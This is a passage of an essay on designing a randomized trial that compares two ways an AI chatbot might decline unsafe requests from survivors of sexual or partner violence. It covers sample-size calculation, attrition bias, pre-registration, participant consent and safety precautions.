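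Trials that do measure behaviour can easily be too small to detect an effect. *Effect of a Smartphone App (S-Check) on Actual and Intended Help-Seeking* tested an app for people who use methamphetamine. By day 28, 45.5% of the app group had recently sought professional help, compared with 23.5% of the waiting-list group. But only 84 people remained in the trial, the app group had been ahead at the start (33.3% against 21.6%), and the day-28 difference was not significant in the main analysis. A trial of that size would have only about a 15% chance of detecting a rise in help-seeking from 40% to 50%.

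### A trial of two acceptable replies

A trial with survivors could compare two replies that survivors and clinicians had already judged acceptable. In both, the AI system would acknowledge the disclosure, openly decline the unsafe part of the request and name a suitable service. In the longer reply, it would also help with the safe parts and ask what might make the service hard to contact. It is uncertain which reply would lead more survivors to seek help, because the longer one could either prepare them to talk to someone or make them feel they no longer need to.

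The participants would be adults who have experienced sexual or partner violence and are not in immediate danger. Before the conversation, they would report how ashamed they feel, what help they already receive, and whether they would rather talk to a person or an AI. They would then write to the chatbot about whatever they chose.

Many conversations will never call for a refusal, so the computer should choose a person's refusal style only when one of their messages first calls for one. If it assigned styles to everyone at sign-up and only half of them later received a refusal, an effect of 10 percentage points among those people would shrink to 5 across the whole group. The trial would then need about 1,529 people per arm instead of the 385 calculated below.

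Participants would rate how ashamed and invalidated they felt straight after the exchange, then say whom they would be willing to tell next. The main outcome would be whether they sought help within six weeks, from a professional or from someone they know. Researchers should also ask whether participants had wanted help, since a survivor who decides against a service may be making a good choice.

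Suppose that 40% of people would seek help after the brief reply, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 50%. The number needed in each arm is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 385

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the replies were equally good, the trial would still show a significant difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The 0.24 (0.4 × 0.6) and 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) measure how much the outcome varies from person to person in each arm, and 0.10 is the rise to detect.

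A rise of ten points may be optimistic. The Oklahoma police programme, which put women on the telephone with a human advocate, was associated with a rise of about nine points, and a change in a chatbot's wording may well do less.

The trial would also have to recruit more than 385 people per arm, because some will drop out. If 30% do, it would need 550 per arm. Losses in online studies can be much higher. Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people in their 28-day study and analysed 981. At that rate, this trial would need about 1,000 per arm. In *Expectation framing in psychotherapy*, an experiment with videos about seeking treatment, the researchers could link one-week follow-up answers to earlier ones for only 26 of 123 people.

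Recruiting more people doesn't correct the bias that arises when different kinds of people drop out of each arm. Suppose the two replies work equally well, and 154 of the 385 people in each arm (40%) seek help. If a third of those who didn't seek help leave one arm and nobody leaves the other, the first arm will have 154 help-seekers among 308 people, or 50%, while the other stays at 40%. The result would be a false difference of the size the trial was designed to detect. Researchers should work hardest to reach people who stop answering, and report how the result would change under different assumptions about them.

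A survey that asks survivors about seeking help may prompt them to seek it, since check-ins increased the use of services in the eating disorder trial. Both arms should get the same few surveys, so that the comparison stays fair even if help-seeking rises in both.

Finally, the researchers should register the main outcome and the analysis before they start. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, a systematic review, describes a trial of the *Man Therapy* programme that found no effect on whether men began to see a counsellor. A later analysis found an effect on a different measure of professional help-seeking, but the researchers had not specified that measure in advance, and the result was significant only after statistical adjustment.

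### Protecting the people who take part

Researchers should not deliberately give survivors invalidating replies in an experiment. They can instead study harsher refusals by asking people to rate written examples or by interviewing users who have already received such refusals. They can also ask students about ordinary embarrassments, as Catton and colleagues did, though the results may not apply to violence.

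Catton and colleagues let students believe that a psychologist was reading their stories. Survivors should know that they are writing to an AI, that it will decline some requests, and that the study compares two ways of doing so. They also need to know who can read the conversation and whether anyone on the research team would have to report abuse. Researchers should ask separately for permission to reuse the transcript for training a model.

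An abuser may see the study's messages, so researchers should give the study a neutral name, ask each woman for a safe way and time to contact her, and never mention violence in a reminder. They should store names apart from transcripts and delete contact details after the last survey. They should keep full transcripts only if the analysis requires them, because a court may be able to demand any records that still exist.

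Everyone in the trial should be able to reach a trained advocate, whichever reply they get. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, which describes a chatbot for depression in Hong Kong, recommends that a future trial give both groups their usual care, compare the chatbot with another active digital programme, and monitor harm by rules set in advance. The same safeguards would suit a trial with survivors.

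If a participant describes immediate danger, the study conversation should stop and a person should take over, even if this means losing her data. An independent committee should also regularly compare the two arms of the trial for serious events, such as suicide attempts or an abuser discovering the conversation, and should be able to pause the trial.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If the two replies were equally safe and the committee tested for a difference five times at the 5% level, it would find one by chance in about 14% of trials. Statisticians usually correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. That is sensible before declaring one reply better, but the committee should need less evidence to pause for possible harm, because a participant could die if it misses a danger, while an unnecessary pause uses some time and money.
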